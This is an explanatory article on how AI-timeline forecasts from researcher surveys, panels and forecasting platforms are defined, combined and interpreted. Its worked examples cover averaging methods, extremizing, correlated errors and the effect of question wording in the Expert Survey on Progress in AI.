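# Expert Consensus and Individual Forecasts of AI Timelines

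## What are a consensus timeline and an individual's forecast?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI capability will first exist. AI researchers, professional forecasters and the heads of AI companies all publish timelines, most of which concern machines that match or exceed people across nearly all kinds of work. An individual's forecast is one person's judgement of the date. A consensus timeline, or aggregate forecast, is a date (or a set of probabilities over dates) computed from many people's forecasts. The word "consensus" is a little misleading, because the forecasters may disagree. For example, the average of a 2030 forecast and a 2090 forecast is 2060, a date neither forecaster expects.

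The two kinds of forecast sometimes converge, and the convergence is hard to interpret. A forecaster may keep to one date for years while the median answer in expert surveys moves towards it, and then claim to have been proved right. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who in 1999 forecast human-level AI by 2029, describes his own experience roughly this way. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalled the experts' date coming down while he was "still saying 2029". Survey forecasts did get earlier. In 2016 AI researchers as a group gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and by December 2024 that year had become 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

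There are at least four explanations for a movement like that, and they don't all reflect well on the forecaster.

The group may have revised its forecast because AI systems did things sooner than researchers expected. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports that researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. That miss was a good reason to revise, though it doesn't prove that this is why they did. Forecasters were also surprised after the 2024 survey. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored various groups' forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (generalists selected for their accuracy on earlier short-range questions) and the general public had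 underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. These later misses came too late to explain the move from 2061 to 2042, but they are a reason for forecasters to move their dates again.

Or people may have copied one another. A researcher who reads that respected colleagues now expect human-level AI in the 2030s can move her own forecast earlier without learning anything new about AI. Colleagues who read her new forecast can then do the same.

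The median can also fall without anybody changing their mind, if different people answer. The people now entering the field may be those who expect AI soon. Organisers also change whom they invite. For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) invited authors from six publication venues, up from two. They found similar opinions at the old and new venues, so the wider invitation list is a poor explanation for the fall in that survey's median.

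Finally, people can define the same term differently. One person might use "human-level AI" to mean a machine whose typed conversation a judge can't tell from a person's, while another might mean a machine that can do every job.

All four can act together. Suppose a company releases an impressive model. Some researchers revise their forecasts because of what it can do, and others because they hear that their colleagues have revised theirs. Students who find it exciting take up AI and later answer the next survey. A forecasting site writes a harder or easier question because its old one is nearly satisfied. Newspapers then report a single number that combines all these effects. Even if evidence caused the whole shift, the researchers' date had not reached the forecaster's by 2024. It had moved 19 years closer to 2029 since 2016 but was still 13 years later.

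### A forecast as a curve

Because nobody knows the year, a cumulative distribution states a forecast better than a single year does. It is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. The median year is when the curve reaches 50%, and the 10% and 90% years are defined the same way.

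Three points are enough for a usable sketch of such a curve. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, then fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, maintains a table of past surveys. It lists the 2023 group forecast for machines that can do every task as 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 and 90% by 2186. So the group put a 40% chance on the twenty years from 2027 to 2047, another 40% on the next 139 years, and 10% on a later date or never. Anyone who hears only "2047" will probably imagine a similar margin of error on both sides, which is badly wrong here. They will also miss the 10% chance that such machines would exist by 2027, then four years away.

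A curve need not reach 100%, because a forecaster may think the event will never happen. This makes conditional forecasts easy to misread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most members of the institute's panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median year was 2050, *if* that happens at all. Half of 80% is 40%, so 2050 is the year of a 40% chance. The conditional 75% year was 2065, which works out at 60% overall. The ordinary median year must therefore lie somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough arithmetic. The figures are medians of separate answers, and there may be no single expert who holds all of them.)

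### Uncertainty is not disagreement

A group's forecast can cover a wide range of years because each member is uncertain or because the members disagree with each other. The median year doesn't measure either the uncertainty or the disagreement.

Two groups of five people could both have a median forecast of 2040. In the first, the members' own median years are 2038, 2039, 2040, 2041 and 2042. In the second, they are 2028, 2034, 2040, 2062 and 2095. Members of the first group hardly disagree, yet each may be very unsure, giving the event a 10% chance by 2029 and a 90% chance by 2100. Members of the second group may each be nearly certain that the event will fall within two years of their own date. If so, at least four of them will be wrong, and it would be worth finding out why they disagree. The first group has little disagreement to investigate, and a planner has to prepare for a very wide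 range of dates.

Averaging several forecasters' probability distributions combines their uncertainty and their disagreement into one overall spread. With equal weights, the variance of the averaged distribution is the mean of the individual variances, which measures uncertainty, plus the variance of the individual means, which measures disagreement. If every forecaster centres on 2040 with a standard deviation of ten years, the total is 100 + 0. If half are certain of 2030 and half are certain of 2050, it is 0 + 100. The total is the same in both cases, so it can't show on its own whether the group is unanimous or split.

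Published charts can also be misread. Grace and colleagues drew a 95% confidence band around their average curve, and the band was narrower for 2023 than for 2022. It narrowed because about four times as many people took part, not because researchers had come closer to agreeing. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average, however much individual forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues warn against taking the narrower band as a sign of agreement.

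Economists have studied the difference between disagreement and uncertainty for longer, because their surveys ask forecasters for probabilities over a range of outcomes as well as a best guess. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) describe the main American and European surveys in *Surveys of Professionals*. D'Amico and Orphanides (2008), in *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Forecasting*, used the American answers to trace uncertainty and disagreement about inflation back to 1968. For the euro area, Rich and Tracy, in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, found that uncertainty depended heavily on the forecaster, that disagreement depended heavily on the time period, and that the two had no economically meaningful relationship. This result may not carry over to AI, because forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment can soon be checked against official statistics.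 Still, it is a reason to be wary of treating a tight cluster of dates as a sign that the individual forecasters are confident.

### Independent impressions and all-things-considered views

When a forecaster gives a date, it may or may not already take other people's opinions into account. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines an independent impression as what someone would believe if they were not adjusting for what others believe. An all-things-considered view includes that adjustment. Moving a forecast towards someone else's because they hold it is called deference. Gregory Lewis made the same distinction using the terms "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered" (EA Forum, *Independent impression*).

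A forecaster's independent impression can take into account other people's reasons for a belief, but not the bare fact that they hold it. For example, if a colleague argues that a shortage of electricity will hold AI back, and the forecaster moves her date later because she finds the argument good, her independent impression has changed.

Say her own reasoning gives 2035. She learns that the researchers' median is 2047, thinks they may know things she doesn't, and publishes 2040. Later the researchers' median falls to 2042. If she gives it the same weight as before, she now publishes 2038, even though her own reasoning still gives 2035.

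A person who has to act on a date would be unwise to ignore what other informed people think. But forecasts that take other people's views into account cause a problem when they are averaged to make a consensus. If ten people each leaned towards a published median before answering, that median is counted ten times in their average, and the ten forecasts look more independent than they are. A survey that asks only for a date gets an unknown mixture of what people concluded on their own and what they believe after considering other people's views.

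### Updating on evidence

To say that a forecast should follow the evidence is vague until there is a rule for how far it should move. Bayes' rule supplies one. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)].

P(H) is the prior, the probability before the evidence came in. Let H be "AGI will exist by 2035", with a prior of 20%. Suppose an AI system then finishes a difficult project unaided. The forecaster estimates that there was a 60% chance of seeing this by now if H is true and a 20% chance if H is false. The top of the fraction is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the bottom is 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.28. The new probability is 0.12/0.28, or about 43%.

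Only the ratio of three matters, which is easier to see with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or 43% again. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of one, so it should not change anyone's probability, however impressive it looks.

A second forecaster who began at 60% and agrees about the ratio ends at about 82%. Both forecasters have updated correctly, but the gap between them has narrowed only from 40 percentage points to 39. More evidence of the same strength would bring them closer (after three independent pieces in total, they stand at about 87% and 98%), so a sudden convergence requires either a great deal of evidence or some other explanation.

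Another person's forecast can serve as the evidence E. It deserves weight to the extent that the person would be more likely to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. If they merely copied it from someone whose view the forecaster has already counted, the likelihood ratio is close to one.

### What the dates refer to

In their surveys, Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labor (FAOL) as the point when the same is true for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. Researchers date FAOL decades later than HLMI, at 2098 against 2042 in the latest round that Portfolio reports, even though the two definitions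 seem to describe almost the same event.

AGI generally means AI at or above human level across most cognitive work, but it has no settled precise definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists a range of definitions.

| Term and user | What the machines must be able to do | Physical work | Cost |
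|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task, better than human workers | Included | Below human cost |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better than human workers | Included | Below human cost |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | At most five times human cost |
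| AGI, Sarma and colleagues | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level | Not specified | Not specified |

Even careful readers confuse these definitions. Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey told respondents to think of feasibility. They also define the 2023 survey's HLMI using an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, which set a much lower bar for the same term, requiring only that machines "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Language models drafted most of the RAND text and the researchers checked it, which may or may not have contributed to these errors. Sarma and colleagues are right, though, that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, since a capability can exist for years before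 it changes the economy.

The forecasts come from three main kinds of source. Researcher surveys question people who publish on AI. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with a fresh sample each time. Standing panels question the same people repeatedly. One example is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which 264 experts and superforecasters took part in both the first wave, in mid-2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus publish a running aggregate of forecasts from volunteers, who can revise them at any time.

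In February 2026, the Metaculus aggregate forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. The question uses its own four-part definition of AGI, which the 80,000 Hours review criticises as too strict in some ways and too loose in others. It requires general robotic abilities, which a machine could lack and still do most office work. It also leaves out long projects and original scientific insight, so a machine could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI. Because the respondents and the definition both differ, the gap between 2033 and the researchers' 2042 could exist even if no one had learned anything new or copied another forecast.

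## How are many forecasts combined into one?

The same forecasts can produce different combined dates, because there are several respectable ways to combine them. Forecasters disagree so much about AI that the choice of method can move the result by decades.

Suppose five people, A to E, forecast when AGI will exist. Each gives the chance that it will exist by 2040, the chance that it will exist by 2060, and the year by which that chance reaches 50%. The last four rows of the table combine their answers in different ways.

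| | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2060 | Year of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 15% | 2150 |
| B | 5% | 25% | 2100 |
| C | 10% | 35% | 2075 |
| D | 60% | 85% | 2037 |
| E | 90% | 97% | 2031 |
| Mean of probabilities | 33% | 51% | Just before 2060 |
| Median | 10% | 35% | 2075 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 22% | 59% | Before 2060 |
| Mean of years | – | – | 2079 |

These answers are invented, but the disagreement among them is realistic. When the 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%, according to a reanalysis of the survey's data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

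### Combining probabilities

The simplest method is to add up the probabilities and divide by the number of people:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

For 2040, the average is (2 + 5 + 10 + 60 + 90)/5, or about 33%. Statisticians call this method the linear pool, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces it back to at least 1961. Grace and colleagues used it for the researcher surveys, averaging everyone's probability for each year to draw the group's curve.

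Three of the five people think AGI by 2040 is unlikely and two think it is likely. None of them believes 33%, and the nearest forecasts are C's 10% and D's 60%, so a headline reporting that experts see a one-in-three chance would not describe anyone's opinion. A probability of 33% might still be sensible to act on, because someone who thinks that exactly one of the five has the right probability, and has no idea which, should believe 33%.

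The median is the middle answer, 10%. It is hard to distort, and would still be 10% if A and B dropped to zero and D and E rose to 100%. But it depends entirely on the middle person's answer. If C changed her answer to 70%, the median would jump from 10% to 60%, while the mean would rise only from 33% to 45%. In a survey of hundreds of people, one person usually can't do this because there are other answers close to the middle on either side. A small shift of opinion can still move the median a long way if the group has split into two camps with few people between them. A compromise is to drop the highest and lowest answers and average the rest, which here gives 25%.

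The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. Turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

odds = [p₁/(1−p₁) × p₂/(1−p₂) × … × pₙ/(1−pₙ)]^(1/n), and probability = odds/(1 + odds).

The five sets of odds are 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 1.5 and 9. Their product is about 0.0016, and the fifth root of that is 0.276. As a probability, this is 0.276/1.276, or about 22%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer.

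The geometric mean of odds differs from the ordinary mean mainly in how it treats very small and very large probabilities. If A lowers her forecast from 2% to 0.02%, a hundredfold drop, the ordinary mean hardly changes (33.4% to 33.0%), but the geometric mean of odds falls from 22% to 10%. The larger change is appropriate if A has learned something decisive, but not if she is just overconfident.

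The geometric mean of odds also changes with evidence as a single forecaster's odds would. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a project was three times as likely to have happened by now if AGI is coming by the stated date than if it isn't. If all five people agree about this, they each multiply their odds by three. The geometric mean of their odds also triples, and the combined probability goes from 22% to 45%, as it would for a single person who started at 22%. The ordinary mean goes from 33% to 45%, but a single person who started at 33% would have gone to 60%. So a consensus computed as an ordinary mean can seem to change too little even though every member updated correctly.

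*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the ordinary mean. In its example, one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, so the mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If one expert is right and the other is mistaken, and we can't tell which, then 5.5% is correct. If each knows something the other doesn't, the answer depends on what they know, so neither formula is obviously right.

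The geometric mean of odds doesn't work well with answers of exactly 0% or 100%. A probability of zero means odds of zero, which make the whole product zero. If A says 0%, the group's answer is 0% even if the other four all say 99%. If E also says 100%, her odds are infinite, and the product is undefined. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence could ever change a 0% forecast, but hardly anyone who types "0" into a survey means that, and they probably just mean that the chance is too small to bother with.

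One fix is to replace each zero with a small number, but the combined forecast then depends heavily on the number chosen. If A answers 0%, replacing her answer with 1% gives a combined forecast of 19%, while 0.1% gives 13% and 0.01% gives 9%. Many researchers answered 0% or 100% in the 2023 survey, and Adamczewski rejected this fix for a headline result because the choice of number is so subjective.

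### Combining years

All of these methods fix a year and combine the probabilities. Quantile averaging instead fixes a probability and combines the years. For example, the mean of the five people's 50% years is 2079. Repeating this for every other probability produces a whole curve. Taking the mean of the same five people's probabilities gives a curve that reaches 50% about twenty years sooner.

Averaging years works badly when some forecasts are very late. Forecast dates can't be earlier than today, but there is no limit on how late they can be. If A had said 3000 rather than 2150, the mean year would be 2249. If she had said "never", there would be no mean year. When researchers in the 2023 survey were asked how long it would be until there was a 50% chance of FAOL, their mean answer was roughly 784,000 years and their median answer was 70.

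The median, by contrast, is the same whether one combines probabilities or years. Adamczewski noticed this and suspected that it was a theorem. It is easy to show for an odd number of forecasters whose probability curves rise steadily. The median probability for 2075 is at least 50% if most forecasters give at least 50% for that year. This is equivalent to most forecasters' probabilities reaching 50% by 2075, which means that the median year for reaching 50% is 2075 or earlier.

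Averaging years and averaging probabilities also produce curves of different shapes. Suppose two forecasters have bell curves centred on 2030 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of five years. Averaging their years produces a bell curve centred on 2045, also with a standard deviation of five years. Because 2045 is three standard deviations from both forecasters' central dates, the combined forecast concentrates its probability around a time that both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities, as the linear pool does, keeps the two humps, with a dip between them, and gives a standard deviation of about 16 years.

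Quantile averaging would look much more sensible if the two forecasters had chosen 2038 and 2042. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that its combined forecast is sharper (less spread out) than the linear pool's and keeps the shape of the individual forecasts when they all have the same shape.

### Why averaging helps

Why combine forecasts at all, instead of using the best forecaster's? Mostly because nobody knows beforehand who that is, and averaging comes with a guarantee. For any set of forecasts and any outcome,

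(average forecast − truth)² = average of (each forecast − truth)² − average of (each forecast − average forecast)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. This follows because each person's error is the crowd's error plus the difference between that person's forecast and the crowd's. When these errors are squared and averaged over everyone, the cross terms vanish, because the crowd's forecast is the average and differences from an average add up to zero.

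For the five people, the outcome is 1 if AGI arrives by 2040 and 0 if it doesn't. The squared difference between a probability and the outcome is called the Brier score, and lower is better. If AGI arrives, the five Brier scores are 0.96, 0.90, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.569, while the mean forecast scores 0.444. If AGI doesn't arrive, the five scores average 0.237 and the mean forecast scores 0.112. The difference is 0.125 in both cases, which is the variance of the five forecasts.

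So as long as the members disagree, the mean is certain to do better than they do on average, though individual members can still beat it. If AGI arrives, D and E beat the mean easily, and if it doesn't, A, B and C do.

Davis-Stober (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, defines a crowd as wise if its combined judgement has a smaller expected squared error than that of a randomly chosen member. This is a low standard, but it is the relevant one for a reader who would otherwise trust whichever expert they happened to come across. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a guarantee that would hold even if an adversary chose what each expert knew. They found that no useful guarantee is possible if the adversary is unrestricted, but that averaging does substantially better than trusting a random expert as long as the experts' information has diminishing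 returns, meaning that each extra expert's knowledge adds less when one already has the others'.

Disagreement is not valuable in itself. Adding a sixth person who gives a wild answer increases the spread, but it also increases the average individual error, and can easily make the combined forecast less accurate.

### Why a thousand forecasters may count as three

Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but not an error that everyone makes. If all five people overlook the same obstacle to AGI, the average won't account for it either.

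To put a number on this, suppose that each forecaster's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r. The variance of the average forecast's error is then

σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n].

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays where it is. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the part due to correlation as a constant price, which adding experts does not reduce. For n independent forecasters the variance would be σ²/n. Comparing the two shows how many independent forecasters the group is worth:

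effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At r = 0.3, ten people count as 2.7 independent forecasters, a hundred count as 3.26 and a thousand count as 3.33. The number can never exceed 1/r, however many people take part. At r = 0.1, the thousand would count as about ten. An organiser who already has a hundred respondents would therefore gain much more from adding people whose mistakes would be different than from adding more people like them.

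If individual forecasts typically miss by 20 years, the average of a thousand independent ones would typically miss by less than eight months. But if the errors of any two forecasts had a correlation of 0.3, the average would typically miss by about 11 years.

That 0.3 is only an illustration. Measuring the correlation properly takes many questions with known outcomes, and the arrival of AGI is a single event that hasn't happened. Researchers have measured dependence in easier settings. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) reports an experiment by Kohli in which nine AI language models, from seven model families, judged the logical relationship between pairs of sentences. Together they provided about as much information as two independent votes, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula above. That figure can't be assumed to hold for human forecasters of AGI, but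 the experiment shows that apparently separate opinions can provide much less information than the same number of independent ones.

AI researchers' forecasts are probably substantially correlated. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that people who decide independently tend to rely on similar information or interpret it in similar ways, and that social influence can increase the correlation. AI researchers read many of the same papers, use the same few leading models and learn about the same trends. If those trends mislead one researcher, they will probably mislead many others.

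A survey's results can't show how much error the forecasters share. In the simple model above, the expected variance among the forecasts is about (1 − r)σ², so when forecasters share more error, their answers are closer together and the consensus looks more convincing. A narrow confidence band doesn't rule out shared error.

### Why the mean is too cautious

Forecasters are calibrated if events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. The average tends to be underconfident, meaning that it stays too close to the middle.

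*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates the reason with an example. A basket holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Somebody picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip and then give the probability that it is the two-headed coin. A forecaster who sees heads should say 2/3, and one who sees tails should say 0, because the two-headed coin can't land on tails. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated if they answer this way.

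Suppose the two forecasters saw different flips. If both flips were heads, each forecaster says 2/3, so the mean is also 2/3. That is too low, because someone who knew about both flips would say 4/5. If one flip was heads and the other tails, the mean is 1/3, which is too high, because the right answer is 0. Each forecaster has sensibly allowed for not knowing what the other saw, and averaging keeps that allowance even though the group as a whole has the missing information.

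If both forecasters saw the same flip and it was heads, 2/3 is the right answer. An outsider who hears only that both forecasts are 2/3 can't tell whether the forecasters saw the same flip or different ones.

The same thing happens with whole curves. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proved that if the individual curves are on average neither too wide nor too narrow, their linear pool is too wide. The extra width comes from the disagreement term in the pool's variance. *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2021) suggests removing that term, and its adjusted pool did better than the ordinary one in simulations. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, quantile averaging is better calibrated than the linear pool, though still underconfident.

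All this assumes that the individual forecasts are good. People often draw their curves too narrowly, and then the pool's extra width is useful. Gneiting and Ranjan think this partly explains why the linear pool has worked so well in practice. It is unknown whether AI researchers' curves are too narrow. If they are, averaging the probabilities is a crude but helpful correction, and narrowing the pool would undo it.

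### Extremizing

If the average is too cautious, one remedy is to push it away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

new probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which raises the odds to the power a. When a is 1, nothing changes. When a is 2.5, the five people's mean for 2040 falls from 33% to 15%, and their geometric mean of odds falls from 22% to 4%.

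The paper's first reason is random error. A forecaster whose best estimate would be 99% can err upwards by only one percentage point but downwards by much more, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. They don't pull the median in the same way. The second reason, illustrated by the coin example, is that people make less extreme forecasts when they know they are missing information, which affects the median as well.

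Baron and colleagues then looked for the value of a that would have worked best on 80 two-outcome questions from a forecasting study of international events. For the mean, it was 2.43 among people who rated themselves relatively expert on a question and 3.08 among the rest. For the median, the values were 1.78 and 2.34. The lower values for self-rated experts and for the median fit the explanation, since people who believe they know more have less reason to hold back, and the median needs no correction for noise. Extremizing the self-rated experts' mean improved its Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a one-parameter formula for such adjustments and tested it on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts.

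Those gains came from questions about elections and similar events, where different people can easily know different things. Satopää and colleagues worked out how the right amount of extremizing depends on the overlap in what forecasters know. In their model, a random element affects how far the average should move on any one question, but the typical amount contains the factor

n / (1 + (n − 1)λ),

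where λ is the share of each forecaster's information that any other forecaster also uses. This is the formula for the effective number of forecasters, with overlapping information in place of correlated errors. For five people, the factor is 2.8 when they share 20% of their information and only 1.1 when they share 90%. If they share all of it, the average needs no adjustment. The model implies more extremizing for large, diverse and expert groups, and less for groups that collaborate, share resources or face a hard problem.

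By that standard, the case for extremizing AI timeline forecasts is weak. Most of the relevant evidence is public, the forecasters talk to one another, and the question is among the hardest to forecast. Some researchers have private knowledge of unreleased systems, which is a reason to extremize slightly, but hardly a reason to use an exponent of 2.5.

Moving a combined forecast away from 50% makes sense if people would say 50% before seeing any evidence. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that the forecast should move away from the prior probability the forecasters shared. In Phoenix, it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is bolder than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%.

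This can reverse the direction of the adjustment. Suppose the five people would all have given AGI by 2040 a 10% chance before looking at the evidence. Their mean of 33% is above that, so the adjustment should raise it. Increasing the mean's distance from 10% by half gives 45%, whereas increasing its distance from 50% by half gives 25%. Lichtendahl and colleagues also found that when experts share enough information, the best combined forecast can be less extreme than the average.

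*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that averages of years also need extremizing, which means moving them away from the value one would expect without the forecasters' information. For daily temperatures, past records supply that value. The arrival of AGI has no comparable record, and people who disagree about the date would probably disagree about that value too.

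Extremizing can also make a bad forecast worse, as *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns, because it pushes an average that is on the wrong side of 50% further from the truth. A forecaster with dozens of settled questions can check whether the gains outweigh such losses and choose the exponent accordingly, but nobody can do that for AGI.

The usual formula doesn't change the median year, because a probability of 50% stays at 50% whatever the exponent. It does change the rest of the curve, especially the chance of a very early arrival. The researchers' group forecast in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. An exponent of 2.5 would leave the median at 2047 but cut that 10% chance, which is worth preparing for, to 0.4%, which most people would ignore.

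## What does the median year in a survey of AI researchers mean?

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the median year for machines that can do every task was 2047, the year in which an average of about 1,700 people's probability curves crosses 50%. The organisers didn't ask anyone about 2047, and respondents may not have given that year themselves. The figure is easiest to understand by following one person's answer from the invitation to the headline. At several points the organisers could reasonably have made a different choice, and some of the alternatives would have moved the year by decades.

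### From an invitation to three numbers

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found email addresses for 92% of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. They described the survey only vaguely in the invitations, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on the subject. In a pilot, they offered one group $50 and another group nothing. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone $50. When the survey closed, nine days after the main invitation, 2,778 people had replied, or 15% of those with working addresses.

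To keep the survey short, the organisers put most questions to a random subset of respondents. The HLMI date comes from 1,714 people's answers and the FAOL date from 774.

Suppose that one researcher receives the HLMI question. The survey software also assigns her at random to one of two forms of question, which she keeps throughout. In the fixed-probabilities form, she gives the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years form, she gives the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The other questions use 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the organisers kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

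A respondent who gets the fixed-probabilities form and types 5, 20 and 50 has given the median answers to its three questions, according to Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data.

### From three numbers to one year

Before doing any calculations, the organisers clean the data. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed answers from 196 people whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible, such as a 40% chance within ten years and a 30% chance within twenty. They converted calendar years such as 2033 into numbers of years and replaced "never" with 100 million years. They report that the size of this number made no difference. Their method averages probabilities, so an answer of "never" adds almost nothing to the average for any year of interest, whether it is entered as a million years or a billion. Cleaning can still change the result slightly. The organisers first reported the 2022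 round's HLMI year as 2059, then revised it to 2060 after improving their code and data cleaning.

Next, the organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, and they choose the pair that comes closest to the points. For the researcher who typed 5, 20 and 50, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years gives probabilities of about 10%, 50% and 88%, which is close to what she said.

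Other people's answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't usually pass through three points. Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve fits poorly, it tends to match two of the points and miss the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. He informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But the choice of curve matters very little to the combined forecast, which hardly changed when he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through all three points.

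Finally, the organisers average everyone's probability for each year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. For HLMI this was 2047, 24 years after the survey.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The two forms of question ask for the same information. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should say so in either form. The software assigned the forms at random, so the two groups should also have held similar opinions, but their answers were very different. The table shows Adamczewski's tabulation of the median answers for how far away HLMI was.

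| Chance of HLMI | People who gave years | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |

Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put HLMI twice as far into the future as those who gave years for fixed probabilities. The averaged curves show the same doubling. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-probabilities group's curve reaches 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while the fixed-years group's curve takes 34 years, until 2057. They don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weight the two equally and get 2047. That is a reasonable compromise, but it means the headline year depends partly on how the organisers divided the respondents. If three-quarters of them had received the fixed-years form, and the organisers had simply averaged all the curves, the same researchers with the same beliefs would have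 produced a later date.

The effect also appears with nearer, more concrete milestones, such as when machines will be able to do the job of a retail salesperson. Among respondents asked for the year by which this had a 50% chance of being feasible, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. But when others were asked for the chance that it would be feasible by 2043, their median answer was only 50%, which makes 2043 the typical 50% date for that group.

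Differences this large make it risky to compare surveys that use different words. Another research team ran a follow-up to the 2016 survey in 2019 but changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts considers much of the follow-up's data not directly comparable with ESPAI's. Almost all the questions in AI Impacts' own *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) are identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Keeping the wording fixed doesn't make any single date more accurate, but the same distortion is probably present each time.

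### Asking about tasks or occupations

The choice between tasks and occupations matters even more. In 2023 the group forecast for FAOL reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. Grace and colleagues point out that this is surprising, because an occupation seems to be either a complex task or a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

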